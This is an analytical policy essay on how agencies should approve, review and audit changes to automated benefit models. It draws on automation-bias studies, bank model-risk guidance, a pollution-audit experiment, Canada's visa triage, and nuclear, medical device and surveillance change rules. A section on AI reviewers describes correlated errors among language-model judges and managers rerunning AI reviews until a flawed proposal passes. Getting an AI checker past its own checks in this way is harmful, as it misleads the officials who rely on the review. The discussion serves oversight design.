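Some agencies may hope to make automatic advice safer by having two officials sign each decision. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested a similar idea by comparing two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions, on tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. The study counted omission errors, where people missed a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where people followed the aid although other information contradicted it.

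Crews made commission and omission errors as often as individuals did, and training focused on automation bias reduced only the commission errors. Two caseworkers who look at the same flag from the housing model may therefore both defer to it, and both may overlook a doubtful claim that the model didn't flag. The experiment studied people monitoring a system in operation, so its results apply less directly to approvers deciding whether to extend one. Approvers would face a related risk, though, if they all relied on the same automated test report.

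This result is a reason not to approve proposal (b), automatic suspension, merely because managers add a two-signature requirement. The second signature would be a stronger check if the agency hid both the first caseworker's opinion and the model's score from the second caseworker. DWP already hides the model's score from staff who review requests for advances.

### The cost in time and lost improvements

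Requiring several approvers delays some changes that would help people, even if every approver works carefully. For example, DWP's figures suggest that more Disability Living Allowance claims are underpaid than overpaid, so a sound model for finding wrong awards could bring many claimants money they are owed. Each month of delay leaves those claimants underpaid, and they are unlikely to complain because they won't have heard of the model.

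The delay depends partly on whether approvers review a proposal one after another or all at once. If they go one after another, a refusal ends the process, and the remaining approvers don't need to review the proposal. In the example with three approvers, 100 proposals would need about 245 reviews instead of 300. But if each review takes three weeks, an approved proposal waits nine weeks rather than three. Sah and Stiglitz also find that losses from delay are smallest when everyone evaluates a project at once and largest when each level waits for the one below. Reviewing all at once also prevents approvers from seeing a colleague's signature before they decide.

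A deadline can keep a proposal from being delayed indefinitely, but the rule must specify what happens when an approver misses it. Suppose each approver misses the deadline on 20% of proposals. If silence counts as consent, three approvers pass 1.7 harmful proposals rather than 0.5, and managers have a reason to submit awkward proposals just before a holiday. If silence counts as refusal, the approvers pass only 0.3 harmful proposals but block 50 of the 80 sound ones. It would be better to send an overdue proposal to a deputy with the same responsibility and independence, who must answer within a few days.

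The programme office can also improve and resubmit blocked proposals, so many are not lost for good. If three approvers judge each resubmission afresh, a second attempt cuts the number of blocked sound proposals from 21.7 to about 5.9. Resubmission also helps harmful proposals, and allowing it without limit would undo most of the protection. Under unanimity, each harmful proposal has only a 2.7% chance of approval per attempt, but a 24% chance over ten attempts, so nearly five of the 20 would get through.

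Written reasons make resubmission safer. An approver who refuses proposal (a) because the trial used the wrong error rate tells the programme office what to fix, and the next version should include a new sample. If the office resubmits the proposal without a new sample, the approvers can reject it without repeating the full review. An auditor can also compare the reasons for approving to see whether three people examined the evidence independently or copied the same paragraph.

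Approvers should write these reasons while they have the evidence in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems created opportunities for error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An official who tries to recall the reasons for an approval a year later may likewise sincerely remember a test that nobody ran.

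Some approvers will refuse too much even with good procedures, because they may face an inquiry if a harmful change they signed goes ahead but will seldom face one for blocking a useful change. An auditor can partly correct this by examining refusals as well as approvals and asking what happened to the people each blocked change might have helped.

### Who answers for the decision

Requiring several approvers can leave none of them feeling responsible. Sah and Stiglitz observe that important decisions tend to need more people's approval, which makes each person's role less important, and suggest this may help explain why even senior people feel powerless. After a harmful extension, the lawyer can say the statistics were not a legal matter, the statistician can say the suspension rule was a policy choice, and the official in charge can say both experts approved.

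The usual remedy is to name one accountable official, who must be able to explain the whole decision. Each of the other approvers answers for their own questions and signs a specific statement, such as "the agency has the legal power to make this change", rather than a general approval.

The evidence that accountability makes people more careful is modest. In the flight simulations, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information, and made fewer errors. They discovered this pattern after the experiment, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Naming an official on a form is therefore unlikely to be enough to make that official careful. The official probably also needs time to study the proposal,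 authority to demand another test, and a role in dealing with the consequences, such as reading claimants' appeals.

A named official must not have the power to overrule the others, or the agency would be back to a single approver who passes six of the 20 harmful proposals. The official can refuse a change that everyone else accepts. But if the lawyer vetoes automatic suspension because the agency has no power to impose it, the official can't go ahead, even though they are accountable for the result.

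## What makes a review or audit independent

Approvers rarely test a model themselves and instead rely on a reviewer's report. If the reviewer favours the programme office, a single mistake in that report can mislead every approver, and an auditor with the same bias would leave it uncorrected. Agencies often call both the reviewer and the auditor independent without saying what they are independent of.

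### Six parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, whom they report to, what they are allowed to see, whether anyone publishes their findings, and whether a negative finding has any effect. The table shows typical arrangements for five kinds of reviewer. The inspector general entry follows the US model, and details vary between governments.

| Reviewer | Chosen by | Paid by | Reports to | May see | Findings published? | Effect of a negative finding |
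|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house colleague | The agency | The agency | A manager in the agency | Almost anything | Rarely | Whatever managers allow |
| Another agency | Usually the agency under review | Its own budget or a fee | The agency under review | What that agency shares | Sometimes | Advice |
| Contractor | The agency | The agency | The agency | What the contract allows | If the agency agrees | Advice |
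| Inspector general | The president or agency head | Congress, through the budget | The agency head and Congress | Nearly all agency records | Usually | Recommendations that Congress may take up |
| National audit office | The legislature, or the government with its approval | The legislature | The legislature | Records it has a legal right to see | Almost always | Recommendations, often followed by public hearings |

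An in-house reviewer probably knows the data best but needs the goodwill of the managers who want the change. A contractor who wants more work from the agency may also hesitate to criticize it. The Government of Canada tells its departments to treat payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest and suggests paying the reviewer's institution where possible. It also warns about departments that review each other's work, since each has a reason to be lenient.

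US inspectors general can investigate without the programme office's permission, but the president can remove them, as President Trump did with about 17 at once in January 2025. A national audit office is harder to influence, but it chooses its own topics and rarely examines a change before launch.

Nobody listed in the table can normally stop a change. In Canada, a senior official considers the peer reviewer's report and the department's response before launch, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. An agency that wants more than advice could prohibit the use of a change until, for each major problem, either the programme office has fixed it or an approver outside that office has accepted that problem in writing.

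A review's independence also depends on who decides what the reviewer will look for. Canada's refugee tribunal had outsiders assess 70 randomly selected claims, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board's *Quality Performance in the Refugee Protection Division 2025* (2025). The reviewers reached their own findings, but a directorate of the tribunal had developed the assessment tool. If the programme office wrote the questions about proposal (b), automatic suspension, it might ask whether the model ranks claims accurately but not what happens to people whose payments stop.

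### Effective challenge in banks

Large banks use models to approve loans and estimate losses, and US regulators have published guidance on reviewing those models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the main document, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", a critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A statistician who discovers that only 7.5% of disability flags are correct, but can do no more than write a memo, has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing and influence.

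According to the guidance, using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that does this should consider analysing the new use and its limitations, and should review whether its existing controls can manage the added risk. The guidance also says that a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if someone misapplies it, which describes proposal (b) well.

Internal auditors assess whether the bank's model reviews are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow its policies. They generally do not repeat the work of building or validating a model. In the hypothetical agency, the reviewer would ask whether the model works for disability claims. An internal auditor would ask whether the reviewer ran the tests that the agency's policy requires, and whether anyone acted on the results. This avoids duplicating the review, but an auditor who never recalculates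 a figure could easily approve a mistake if it was well documented.

The Federal Reserve says that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This view has some merit, since a colleague who reworks the numbers is more useful than a separate department that signs whatever it receives, and JPMorgan had a formal review unit in 2012 but still used a badly flawed trading-risk model. But a reviewer's rigour can depend on who chooses and pays them.

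Governments that borrow from SR 26-2 would have to add a way to enforce it, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks must rely on their own risk management for both. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. For now, the guidance doesn't cover bank tools comparable to a caseworker's language-model assistant.

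### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers have tested whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, though for factories rather than software. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The formal rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify any auditor who filed a false report.

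Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
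| Who checked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20%, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees on average, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study. Auditors who charged 24,000 probably skipped some of the measurements.

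Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there.

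The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence that the rules made the difference, rather than the honesty of the people working under them.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the fall depends on a few plants with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

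The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. Auditors' readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. False reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

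More frequent inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes a second trial in which official inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year per plant. Inspectors found more violations, but a preliminary analysis showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

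A government could copy most of the new system for AI reviews. A central office would keep a list of qualified reviewers, assign one to each proposal at random, and pay a fixed fee from a common fund. A second team would redo the main calculations in one review out of five. A reviewer who slanted ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The fee must cover the full cost of the work, or reviewers will do it less thoroughly, no matter how the office chooses them.

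The comparison with Gujarat has limits. A second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading and largely settle who was right, but a second reviewer who recalculates the share of flags that are right may still disagree about whether that share is good enough. Many of Gujarat's auditors also seem to have invented readings, so a government whose reviewers are merely too friendly has less to gain than Gujarat did. I still expect the choice of reviewer to matter there, because a programme office has good reason to favour reviewers who were easy to work with.

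### What the reviewer should test

A reviewer of the benefit model needs the trial's raw data and access to the model, because a finished test report already contains the programme office's assumptions. The Government of Canada says reviewers don't necessarily have to reproduce a system's outputs, but reproducing at least the main figures seems worth the extra days when a change could stop people's payments.

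| What to test | How | Finding that should hold up the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | Compare the five elements of scope with the code and data feeds | An element changes that the proposal calls unchanged |
| Error rate among disability claims | Have specialists check 1,000 claims that the reviewer picks at random | The trial assumed a different rate |
| Share of flags that are right | Recalculate it from raw results, at the planned cut-off and on either side | A small move in the cut-off changes the conclusion |
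| Results for each large group | Count right and wrong flags separately | One group has far more wrong flags, or too few cases to tell |
| Meaning of an "error" | Separate overpayments from underpayments | Many flagged people are owed money |
| Staff behaviour | Give caseworkers old files with and without the score | They accept wrong flags that they would otherwise catch |
| Harm from suspension | Compare the share of right flags with the share needed to justify stopping payment | 7.5% are right, when the earlier example required 77% |
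| Legal power | Ask the lawyer to name the power and any notice it requires | The opinion covers only "reducing fraud" |
| Way back | Switch the new use off in a rehearsal and restart test payments | Nobody can do it within a day |

The first row comes first because a reviewer who accepts a wrong description of the system may carry out every later test well and still miss the main risk. Canadian reviewers must check a department's answers about its system's impact before they go further, and must pause if the answers need correcting.

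On these figures, proposal (b) fails, but proposal (a), the extension to disability benefit, could go ahead as a ranking for document checks if the groups and the staff trial raised no concerns.

### What the auditor should check a year later

Suppose the agency approved (a) and refused (b). A year later, the auditor has to find out whether the agency did what it agreed to do, and whether the model still performs as the reviewer found:

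- **The running version.** The auditor compares the digital fingerprints of the live model and settings with the approved ones, and reads a sample of log entries marked as maintenance.
- **The users.** Access logs show who opened the monthly list. A licensing team among them would be a sign of function creep.
- **The paper trail.** File dates show whether the test results existed when the approvers signed, and whether anyone met the conditions they set.
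- **The consequences.** Payment records show whether staff have started suspending flagged claims by hand, which would bring in proposal (b) without approval.

Auditors need fresh samples to check the system's performance. If 7.5% of flags are still correct, specialists who recheck 400 flagged claims should find about 30 with a serious error. Finding fewer than 20 would be hard to explain by chance.

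The auditor should also sample claims that the model did not flag, which agencies easily forget to check. In the earlier example, 200 of the 89,300 unflagged disability claims contained a serious error, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about two. If specialists found ten, the model would probably be missing around 900 serious errors and catching fewer than half of all serious errors, instead of 80%.

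The auditor should choose the files and keep the choice secret until the day of the audit. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls just for the visit.

### The review of Canada's visa model

Canada's visitor-visa triage shows how a review can become outdated as a system grows. The immigration department, IRCC, began with a 2018 pilot that covered only online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the system that year.

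*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the council praised the model for its transparency. The model was a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple questions. The council called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and judged that other people could reproduce the work. It also examined how the builders had dealt with the small number of refusals in the data, and endorsed retraining the model every three months.

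The council also recommended trying more complex techniques, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. That was arguably better for applicants, and it shows that a department sometimes has good reason to reject a reviewer's advice.

The review concentrated on modelling methods and paid less attention to how officers made decisions. According to its impact assessment, IRCC hides the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers to avoid influencing their decisions. A reviewer could have tested whether that worked, for instance by giving officers the same file through different routes. The review also paid little attention to waiting times. Das and colleagues studied online discussions in which applicants worried about missing jobs, weddings and births. These posts cannot show how the model affected anyone's application, but they suggest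 effects that a reviewer could measure.

Coverage then grew, and by 2020 IRCC was running three triage systems, two for online applications from China and India and a third for visa centres in India (Nalbandian, 2021, *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*). When it extended triage to all other countries in January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it had completed an impact assessment, which rated the system's impact as moderate. The announcement also mentioned an extensive process for finding discriminatory effects, but not a new peer review.

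IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) lists only one peer review, the council's from 2018. According to the assessment, that review "does not cover all considerations" in the directive that Canada introduced in 2019. The department modified the assessment's record in January 2025, according to the Open Government Portal.

IRCC may have commissioned a second review without publishing it, although Canada's rules generally call for publication for systems at this impact level. If it did not commission one, the only outside review predates both the model for applicants from most of the world and years of retraining of the older models. The council's praise for the method may still be deserved, but it is not evidence of how accurately the system sorts applications from Nigeria or Brazil.

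IRCC obtained a review for a related tool that sorts applications to extend a visit. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for that tool includes a summary by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. Both reviewers were outside the department but part of the same federal government.

### An AI system as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could rerun the trial, read every changed line of code and test thousands of cut-offs in an afternoon. It would also have no career to protect. Its independence would depend largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the people and systems whose work it checks.

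*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

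Suppose one model drafts the analysis for a proposal, a second checks it, and each gets 20% of the questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent and each wrong answer is picked at random from three, only about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both fail. Nearly 8% of the answers they agree on are then wrong, and nothing alerts the agency to these errors.

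When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges marked wrong answers as right if they would have given the same answers themselves. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Work from 2026 suggests that a different type of checker does not solve the problem:

- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied systems that grade work against a list of criteria, much as a reviewer uses a checklist. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. The study tested only two such specialised models.
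- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared models' written judgments with probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the written ones and harder to detect.

AI reviewers might also favour their own output, as several studies have reported, but the evidence for this has weakened. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four of those studies and found that, on average, about 90% of the measured preference came from the judges' uncertainty rather than from recognising their own work. Some bias remained. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models did not detectably prefer their own text to other models' text, but did share a preference for text written by models. If the programme office drafts its proposal with AI and a claimants' group writes its objection without it, an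 AI reviewer from another vendor might still favour the proposal.

AI systems also seem worse at judging whether a plan is good than at checking its details. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts and 50% for guessing. It agreed on 69% of the pairs that addressed different research questions.

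The test was small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that both people and models had too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the model could not search the web. Choosing promising research is also a different task from reviewing a benefit model, where many questions have checkable answers.

AI reviewers make the problem from Gujarat easier to repeat, because managers who dislike a result can reword the instructions and run the review again. If an AI reviewer rejects a flawed proposal 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real attempts would be less independent, but managers could also learn from each rejection which wording works.

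An agency can still get much of the benefit of AI review if the central office that assigns reviewers runs the AI itself, with fixed instructions and a log of every attempt, and passes the results to a human reviewer. The AI would recalculate figures and search for undeclared changes, and the human would decide whether the evidence justifies the change, sign the report and answer questions about it. An AI system has no standing of its own to insist on a correction, so it cannot provide effective challenge unless someone with authority pursues its findings.

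### Too few qualified people

Human reviewers are scarce. The Government of Canada generally expects reviewers to have at least five years' relevant experience, a security clearance and specialised knowledge of both technical and ethical issues. It strongly recommends using several people so that a review has all the skills it needs, and suggests allowing one to three months.

Suppose a government makes 200 changes of scope a year and each needs 20 working days of review. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the government would need about 18 full-time reviewers. With six, it could fully review 66 changes, and the other 134 would have to wait, go ahead unreviewed or receive a much lighter check.

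Staff cuts make the pressure worse, because an agency that cannot spare people to watch its AI will probably struggle to find them for reviews. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection still favoured human involvement. These are two officials' views at one conference, and they concern daily operations, not reviews.

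Qualified people also disagree. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers' preferences initially matched those of other experts only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Some of the early disagreement arose because someone had misread a proposal. Two reviewers who write down their views, compare them and then revise them should therefore catch some careless mistakes, but this takes twice as many reviewers, and qualified reviewers are scarce.

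Agencies short of reviewers may want to launch first and review later. The bank guidance allows this for urgent needs if the bank explains the model's limitations to the people affected by its use and adds controls, such as limits on that use. This might be acceptable for a few weeks if the system is reordering document checks, where a mistake means some paperwork for a claimant. It would be a poor way to introduce automatic suspensions, because claimants would be harmed by mistakes that a review could have caught.

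## How nuclear plants, medical software and surveillance warrants sort changes

An agency with few reviewers has to choose which changes to review fully. Suppose it logs 400 changes to its models in a year, from security patches to new uses, and a full review takes 20 working days. Reviewing them all would take 8,000 working days, a year's full-time work for about 36 people. If staff spend half a day sorting each change and send only 40 for full review, the total falls to 1,000 days, which five people could manage. But nobody will look closely at the other 360, so the sorting has to be right.

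Operators of US nuclear plants must compare each change with a list of criteria. Makers of medical software can ask the US regulator to approve a range of changes in advance. British surveillance law requires more consent to add a purpose to a warrant than to remove one.

### Nuclear plants: criteria that the operator applies

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the calculations showing that it can withstand accidents. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 uses this report to separate changes that the operator can make alone from those that need the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It leads an operator through roughly these steps:

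1. Decide whether the proposal is a "change", meaning an addition, removal or alteration that affects what part of the plant is designed to do, how the plant does it, or the analysis showing that it will work.
2. Check whether another regulation has more specific criteria for this kind of change. If so, use those.
3. Check whether the proposal would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If so, ask the NRC to amend the licence.
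4. Compare the proposal with eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead.
5. If it meets none, write down why no amendment is necessary, and make the change.

The table gives the criteria in plain words, with a possible counterpart for the housing-benefit model.

| A plant needs an amendment if the change would | Counterpart for the benefit model |
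|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | The model wrongly flags noticeably more people |
| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | A data feed fails more often |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | A wrong flag costs the claimant more |
| Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | A failed data feed harms more people |
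| Make a different type of accident possible | A claimant could lose a home because of a flag |
| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | A fault that used to send a needless letter now stops a payment |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The agency exceeds or moves a fixed ceiling on wrong flags |
| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety report | The agency measures the model's performance in a new way |

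Proposal (a), the extension to disability benefit, would raise the number of wrong flags in the earlier example from 9,000 to 18,900, which is clearly more than a minimal increase. Proposal (b), automatic suspension, would leave that number unchanged but would still need outside consent because a wrong flag would have much worse consequences. A list of criteria that covered only the frequency of mistakes would therefore miss proposal (b).

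The regulation also covers new uses of unchanged equipment. If an operator uses a pump in a way that conflicts with the safety report, that use counts as a "test or experiment", and the operator must evaluate it against the same criteria. An agency that copied this rule could not exempt a pilot, or a new use of an existing model, on the grounds that the software had not changed.

Small increases could still add up, because the operator compares each change with the safety report as updated for earlier changes. The regulation does not define a "minimal" increase, but NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, does so for radiation doses. Broadly, a change may use up at most 10% of the gap between the dose the operator currently calculates for an accident and the regulatory limit. Each increase shrinks the gap, so even a long series of changes never reaches the limit.

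Suppose the hypothetical agency set a ceiling of 12,000 wrong flags per 100,000 housing claims, and the model now produces 9,000. Each change could use up to 10% of the remaining gap without outside consent, so the next change could add up to 300 wrong flags and the one after that up to 270. Ten maximum changes would bring the total to about 10,950, since 3,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1,950. Ten rises of 5%, as in the earlier example of small updates, would bring it to about 14,700, which is above the ceiling.

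The comparison also has to be fair. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) cites 1997 advice from the commission's staff that operators should analyse the plant before and after the change using the same accepted method, rather than compare results from two different methods. An agency could easily break this rule by accident. If it installs a new version of its model and also stops counting overpayments below £50 as errors, the new version may appear to miss fewer errors only because fewer overpayments count as errors.

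### How the NRC checks, and what it wants to change

At least every 24 months, the operator must send the NRC a brief description of the changes it has made on its own authority, with a summary of each evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of tests and procedural changes for five years. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), part of the commission's inspection manual, explains which proposals need a written evaluation and how the criteria apply, so an inspector can read an operator's reasons and disagree with them.

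The records have a gap at step 1, though. If an operator wrongly decides that a proposal does not affect any design function, it won't treat the proposal as a "change" that needs an evaluation under the regulation.

If a change needs an amendment, eCFR's *Issuance of amendment* directs the NRC to follow the considerations that govern an original licence, as far as they apply.

The eCFR lists no amendments to 10 CFR 50.59 after December 2024, but in July 2026 the NRC proposed two as part of a much larger revision that President Trump ordered in 2025. The full proposal is just over 550 pages long, with comments due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In late October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised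 under that order. The existing 50.59 criteria therefore still applied then.

One of the two amendments would let operators use numerical risk estimates, such as the expected frequency of reactor core damage, to show that an increase is minimal. Operators could do this only if the NRC had accepted their risk model in an earlier application and the model fully covered the proposed change. They would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of backup protection. They could use the estimates to meet only the two criteria about how often accidents and malfunctions happen. An agency with a similar rule could use statistics to show that proposal (b) would not create more wrong flags, but it would still have to address the harm each wrong flag causes.

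The other amendment would let operators replace a method of analysis without asking the NRC each time, if the NRC had approved their process for testing such methods. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from replacing outdated calculations with more accurate ones, because they must seek a licence amendment to do so. It also points out that other industries are moving from reviewing individual models to reviewing an organisation's process for testing them, and cites FDA as the most prominent example.

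The argument is reasonable, but this approach would leave more judgment to operators, so inspections would matter more. In March 2026 the NRC approved what Nuclear News describes as a leaner, more risk-focused inspection programme. Whether that is enough depends on whether inspectors still look at changes that operators consider harmless.

A benefits agency could adopt the idea with one of the NRC's restrictions. The commission rejects a single generic testing process and would require a separately approved process for each method of evaluation. Similarly, an agency's approved process for testing housing models should not automatically cover disability models, because the records and the definition of an error differ.

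### Medical software: changes approved in advance

A developer may want to retrain software that reads medical scans every few months, and a full application each time would be slow for both the developer and the regulator. A 2022 change in the law gave FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes before the developer makes them. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates to 18 August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 version. The guidance only makes recommendations, so a developer can propose another approach.

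A plan describes the modifications the developer intends to make, explains how the developer will build, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. If FDA authorises both, the developer can make the listed modifications without a new submission for each, as long as every version follows the plan.

A plan has to keep the device within its original intended use. FDA allows limited changes within that use, such as retraining software on more data from a particular group of patients so that it works better for them. Suppose a program checks adults' brain scans for signs of stroke and a doctor reads every scan. Its plan could cover retraining on new adult scans or on images from another make of scanner. Using the program on children, or letting it rule out a stroke without a doctor, would ordinarily need a new submission.

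A change outside the plan falls under FDA's ordinary rules. For most moderate-risk devices, those rules require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

For the housing-benefit model, the first approval could include a plan like this:

| Planned change | Test that each version must pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
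| Retrain every three months on newer housing claims | It wrongly flags no more than 120 of 1,000 freshly checked correct claims, and still catches at least 75% of errors | Keep the old version |
| Move the cut-off within a stated range | At least 40% of flags are right in a new sample | Return to the old cut-off |
| Improve results for pension-age claimants | It passes the retraining test on their claims alone, and does no worse for others | Keep the old version |

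Neither of the managers' proposals would fit, because (a) adds people and records outside the approved use and (b) turns a ranking for document checks into a decision about money. Managers might try to avoid this by writing "other benefits as needed" into the plan. An approver should refuse any entry without an exact description of what will change and how the agency will test it.

Whoever approves such a plan is in effect approving its tests, so the tests have to be demanding. Suppose a retrained model wrongly flags 15% of correct claims, up from 10%. If the plan required a sample of only 100 correct claims and allowed up to 12 wrong flags, the retrained model would pass about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 correct claims and up to 120 wrong flags allowed, it would pass less than 1% of the time, while a model that had stayed at 10% would nearly always pass.

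Repeated attempts make passing by luck more likely, as with resubmitted proposals. The plan should therefore require a fresh sample for each attempt and a record of every failure for an auditor to read.

### Bulk warrants: more consent to add a purpose than to remove one

A bulk interception warrant lets a British intelligence service collect large volumes of communications, mainly ones that people outside the British Islands send or receive. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the warrant must list "operational purposes", and staff may select the collected material for examination only for those purposes. The Secretary of State, a government minister, must personally decide to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. Judicial Commissioners are current or former senior judges who serve fixed terms. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove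 them early, except in a few cases, such as a prison sentence.

The heads of the intelligence services keep a master list of purposes, and the minister must approve each entry. An entry must be more detailed than the Act's broad grounds, such as national security or serious crime. A committee of Parliament receives the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it at least once a year.

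Section 145 of the Act, *Modification of warrants*, treats changes to a warrant differently depending on their direction:

- **Adding or varying a purpose** is a "major modification". The minister must make it and must consider it necessary on grounds that already justify the warrant. It normally takes effect only after a Judicial Commissioner approves.
- **Removing a purpose**, or ending some of the collection, is a "minor modification". A senior official can make it for the minister, who must then receive personal notice of the change and the reasons. If the minister or the official considers that a purpose is no longer necessary, they must remove it.

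The section does not allow modifications that would let the service collect more communications. The service needs a new warrant to do that. Even an unchanged warrant ends after six months unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

Section 146 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the commissioner to review the minister's conclusion that a major modification is necessary. The commissioner applies the principles a court would use in judicial review, with enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. If the commissioner refuses the modification, they must give written reasons, and the minister may then take the matter to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body.

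One weakness of this judicial review is that it mainly concerns whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, so a commissioner may approve a change they would not have made themselves. Another is that the commissioner reviews whether the conduct is proportionate to its aim for a new warrant, but not for an added purpose. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is stricter about warrants for hacking equipment in bulk, and gives the commissioner a further matter to review if a modification widens the conduct that the warrant authorises.

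A service can also reduce the need for later modifications by requesting many purposes at the start. A warrant may specify every purpose on the master list, provided that each is or may be necessary. The commissioner then considers many purposes at once, which probably leaves less time for each.

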